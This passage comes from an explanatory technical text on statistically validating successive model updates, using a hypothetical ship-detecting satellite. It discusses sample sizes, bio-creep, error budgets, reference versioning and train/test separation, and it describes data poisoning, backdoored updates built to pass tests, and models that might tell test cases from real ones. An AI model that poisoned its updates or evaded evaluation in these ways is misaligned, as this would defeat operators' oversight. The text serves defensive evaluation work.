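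The calculation starts from Hoeffding's bound. With n randomly chosen cases, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 (one percentage point) and a failure probability δ of 0.001, n is ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000. If developers plan 32 updates in advance and see no results until the end, the tester divides δ by 32 to keep the total failure probability at 0.001. This raises n to about 55,000.

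If developers see each result before they build the next update, dividing by 32 isn't enough, because the results influence which models they build. Suppose they respond to results in some fixed way and learn only "pass" or "fail". There is one possible first model, two possible second models and four possible third ones, which makes seven for three updates. For H updates the total is 2ᴴ − 1, so Renggli and colleagues divide δ by 2ᴴ. For 32 updates, that is about 4.3 billion. But the number is inside a logarithm, so n rises only to

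(ln 2,000 + 32·ln 2)/0.0002 ≈ 149,000.

Each further update adds about 3,500 cases. A fresh test set for every update would take 32 × 55,000 cases, or nearly 1.8 million. The paper's figures for 32 updates, 51,868 and 145,443, are slightly lower because the paper limits the error in only one direction.

The rule depends on developers learning only whether each model passed or failed. If they received a score from 1 to 100, each test could lead to up to 100 possible next models instead of two, and 32 updates would need about 775,000 cases. No number of cases is enough if an adversary can read the test set and store the answers.

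The tester can also use a smaller test set and replace it as soon as one update passes. Until then, developers have heard only "fail", so there is only one possible history of results and 55,000 cases are enough. This works well if passes are rare, but an operator who approves most updates would need a new set almost every time.

### Saving labels with paired comparisons

Operators usually want to know whether the new version is better than the old one, which is harder to measure than the accuracy of either. If the tester measures the two accuracies separately, each has to be within half a point to get the difference within one point. That takes four times as many cases per version as measuring its accuracy to within one point.

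Running both versions on the same images avoids most of this cost. If they give the same answer on 90% of images, those images contribute nothing to the difference, so there is much less random variation. Bennett's inequality takes this into account. If the versions disagree on at most a share p of images, the number needed is

n = ln(4k/δ)/(p·h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u,

and k is 1, 32 or 2³² in the three situations above. The table uses the same error and failure probability as before, with p at 10%.

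| Updates to test | Accuracy of each version | Gain, versions measured separately | Gain, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38,000 | 152,000 | 17,000 |
| 32 planned in advance | 55,000 | 221,000 | 24,000 |
| 32 chosen in response to results | 149,000 | 596,000 | 63,000 |

The tester can check the 10% limit with unlabelled images, because seeing where two versions disagree doesn't require the right answers. People then have to label only the images on which the versions disagree. Renggli and colleagues give a figure of 2,188 labels per update at a stricter failure probability of 0.0001, but their formula leaves out the correction for a series of updates. Correcting for 32 updates chosen in response to results would raise the figure to about 6,800.

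They also tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's bound required 44,268 test items to measure gains to within two points, but the organisers had published only 5,509. Successive models' predictions differed on at most 10% of items, so with paired comparisons the published items were enough, as long as developers saw no results during testing.

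All these calculations assume that the test images come from the same conditions the satellite works in, and ease.ml/ci does not check for drift. A large test set protects the operator from being misled by luck, but it doesn't replace tests aimed at rare triggers.

### Small losses that add up

An update can pass a fair test and still make the agent slightly worse, because operators may accept a small loss in return for a security fix or lower power use. Suppose an update passes if its accuracy is at most 0.5 percentage points below the previous version's. Then 20 updates in a row could each pass and together lower accuracy from 95% to 85%.

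Drugs can gradually get worse if each new one only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for medical AI. It tracked a model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To be acceptable, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

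Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies in simulations, running each simulation 50 times. In one, which lasted 200 time steps, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal looked acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement, up to step 100.

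| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions (aACP-BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% |

An operator needs to compare each update with both the original and the latest version. In the first simulation, comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing only with the original did badly in the second, because once the model had improved, an update much worse than the latest version could still beat the original.

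The policy aACP-BAC tests each update against every approved version, from oldest to newest, stopping at the first failure. It also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps below a chosen limit, 0.2 in these simulations. Each new test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is old enough. A variant, aACP-BABR, gains extra allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Both policies are slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75% with aACP-BAC and 79% with a policy that approved everything.

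The guarantees hold only if the ranking of the versions stays fairly stable. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, aACP-BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore proposes a policy that adjusts how readily it approves updates and lets the model abstain. For the satellite, abstaining would mean sending an image to a person, which would count as a fixed loss. If conditions change by no more than a known amount per step, the average loss never exceeds that fixed loss plus a chosen margin. However, the method needs correctly labelled new data at every step, and an adversary may be able to corrupt the labels.

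These simulations involved no attacks, but an adversary could exploit bio-creep by making each poisoned update just good enough to pass. Comparing every new version with the launch version limits how far average performance can fall in total. For a fair comparison, the operator has to keep the launch version working and run it on current images, because its score from five years ago may reflect different seas, weather or sensor settings.

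### Error budgets for an unlimited series

ease.ml/ci requires the operator to choose the number of updates in advance, but a satellite may stay in service longer than planned. Recent methods instead fix a total error budget and give each update a smaller share of it. *SGM* (2025) proves that if the shares add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting a bad update is also at most δ, provided each test respects its own share. The tests don't have to be independent of one another. The theorem doesn't promise that any good update will be accepted.

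*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives update number r a share of the total error budget proportional to 1/r². If that budget is 0.4%, the first update gets 0.24%, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%. Under Hoeffding's bound, the tenth update needs only about 1.7 times as many test cases as the first.

They tested the idea on AI agents that analyse data, including one that decides whether two medicines deliver the same amount of active substance. This agent was allowed to wrongly claim equivalence at most 5% of the time. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed an update. The validator froze the new version, then simulated fresh studies in which the medicines were not equivalent, and ran the new version alongside a fixed reference analysis. It approved the update only if the agent's error rate was low enough in every scenario,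 with a margin for chance.

Over 20 runs, no version approved in this way had an error rate above 4.5%, and the final versions had 82% of the statistical power of ideally chosen ones. A fixed benchmark approved versions with error rates above 5% in 20% of runs. A test that required only that each version have more statistical power than the last approved such versions in every run, with error rates of up to 9.8%. In a second example, about product launches, the fixed benchmark approved no bad versions, because it happened to include the situations in which the bad updates failed.

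The result for the improvement test matters most for the satellite, because it supports testing critical requirements separately from average performance. Testers can also easily copy the order of events, freezing the update before they create the test scenes. But the proof covers only the scenarios the tester simulates, and it assumes that a version can't tell simulated cases from real ones.

A strict budget can block useful updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. With a limit of 10%, an operator who accepts 20 updates could expect up to about two bad ones. That may be reasonable for a small loss of accuracy, but a single compromised update can do serious harm, so critical requirements need the stricter budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*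 (2026) also uses shrinking shares and rejects an update when the evidence is inconclusive. It states that its statistical parts are established but that nobody has proved the combination safe for an agent that proposes its own changes.

### When to replace the reference

Approved updates change a satellite's answers, so the operator has to replace part of the reference or every later change test will raise an alarm. Replacing all of it could let an adversary make a large change in small steps. Suppose the launch reference records 91.8% confidence for one cargo ship, with a tolerance of one point, and an adversary lowers this by 0.8 points in each of ten updates. Each version stays within tolerance of the one before, but the confidence ends at 83.8%. A comparison with the launch reference would have raised an alarm at the second update.

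It therefore helps to divide the reference into a permanent part and a working part. The permanent part contains the launch version, its results, and the behaviour that no update should change, such as reporting every tanker above a certain size. The working part contains the current hashes, stored answers and tolerances. The following rules are based on reasoning rather than trials.

1. The operator replaces the working reference only after an approved update has passed its tests on the ground and in orbit. Replacing it to stop repeated alarms would defeat its purpose.
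2. While an alarm remains unexplained, the old reference stays in force.
3. The tester runs the old, new and launch versions on the same items and records a reason for every difference beyond the tolerance. Differences without a reason count towards a running total that has its own limit.
4. The developer signs the list of files, the independent tester signs the results, and a named person at the operator authorises the new reference until a fixed date. Nobody holds more than one of the three keys.
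5. The operator keeps every earlier reference, with working copies of the models, full test answers, training logs and unexplained alarms.

Keeping old evidence lets investigators correct mistakes later. A new scanner may find a backdoor in version 2 after version 4 has entered service. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence name the exact configuration it applies to, its expiry date and everything it depends on. If version 3 started from version 2's weights, and version 4 from version 3's, investigators can see from the record that all three are suspect. The operator can return to version 1 without working out which later results are still reliable.

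### Keeping training data and test data apart

The feedback loop in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* uses field results to improve both the satellites in orbit and the next generation. The loop also gives an adversary a way to compromise the system.

Suppose the ground station uses ships' radio broadcasts to label images. The smugglers paint a pattern on their decks and switch off their radios. The satellite correctly reports their ships, but the ground station finds no matching broadcast and labels each image "empty sea". If engineers retrain the satellite on these supposed mistakes, they teach it to overlook ships with the pattern.

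Engineers should therefore quarantine new field data until someone has checked where it came from. The satellite's apparent mistakes need a second source of labels, such as radar or a person who looks at the image. Engineers can also limit how much data any one ship or route contributes, although the earlier finding that poisoning 0.01% of a language model's data can shift its behaviour suggests a limit alone won't be enough.

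After an alarm, engineers want to repair the satellite by training it on the images it failed on, but an image stops being a fair test once they train on it. The operator can handle this by keeping three separate sets of images.

| Set | Who can see the items | Purpose | What happens to used items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teaching the model | They stay in training |
| Regression | Developers and testers | Checking that old failures have not returned | They may move to training if the tester replaces them |
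| Sealed | Independent testers only | Deciding whether to release an update | They move to the regression set when their permitted uses run out |

Test items move in only one direction, from the sealed set to the regression set to the training set. Renggli and colleagues' system follows the same principle when it releases a used test set to developers. Sealed items also have to stay on the ground, so tests in orbit need their own supply of fresh images.

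The tester should assign whole voyages, not single images, to either the training set or the sealed set. Two pictures of the same ship taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so training on one would reveal the answer for the other if it were in the sealed set. Before developers see any new voyages, the tester can reserve a random tenth of them for the sealed set.

Random selection doesn't remove poisoned items, however. If images of the smugglers' ships enter the sealed set with the label "empty sea", a backdoored model passes those items and a clean one fails them. The sealed set therefore needs the most careful labeling and some scenes whose answers the operator knows for certain, such as images of ships it hired.

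### A record of three rounds

The invented record below follows one satellite through three rounds. The satellite learned on board until the first alarm, after which the operator allowed changes only through updates. Its sealed set has 50,000 images, enough for four pass-or-fail decisions. Each decision compares the new version with the latest approved version and with the launch version. As long as the versions disagree on at most 3% of images, all these comparisons are accurate to within 0.4 points with 99.9% confidence. An update passes only if, even allowing for that error, it loses no more than one point in either comparison.

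| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for update | Alarm: 7 of 100 field tests failed | Planned retraining | Second attempt at retraining |
| Cause of alarm | Poisoned images from one route | No alarm | No alarm before the update |
| New version | Version 2, trained from version 1 without that route | Version 3, trained from version 2 | Version 4, trained from version 2 |
| Change from latest approved version | −0.3 points | −0.4 points | +0.5 points |
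| Change from launch version | −0.3 points | −0.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Regressions in 99 critical cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed test | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Tests in orbit | Pass | Not released | Change test raises an alarm, no cause found |
| Version left in service | 2 | 2 | 2, after rollback |
| Working reference | Reference 2 replaces reference 1 | Reference 2 stays | Reference 2 stays |
| Permanent reference | Launch version, kept | Launch version, kept | Launch version, kept |
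| Items moved | 7 failed scenes to regression | None | Scenes behind the alarm to regression |
| Sealed decisions used | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Signed by | Developer, tester, operator | Tester, operator | Tester, operator |

Version 3 lost at most 0.8 points relative to version 2, so it would have passed if the tester had compared it only with that version. It failed because its loss relative to the launch version could have been as large as 1.1 points. The developers learned only that it had failed. Version 4 passed the sealed test, but the tester did not add its answers to the reference because of the unexplained alarm in orbit. The sealed set can be used for only one more decision, so the tester has to start collecting its replacement before the next round.
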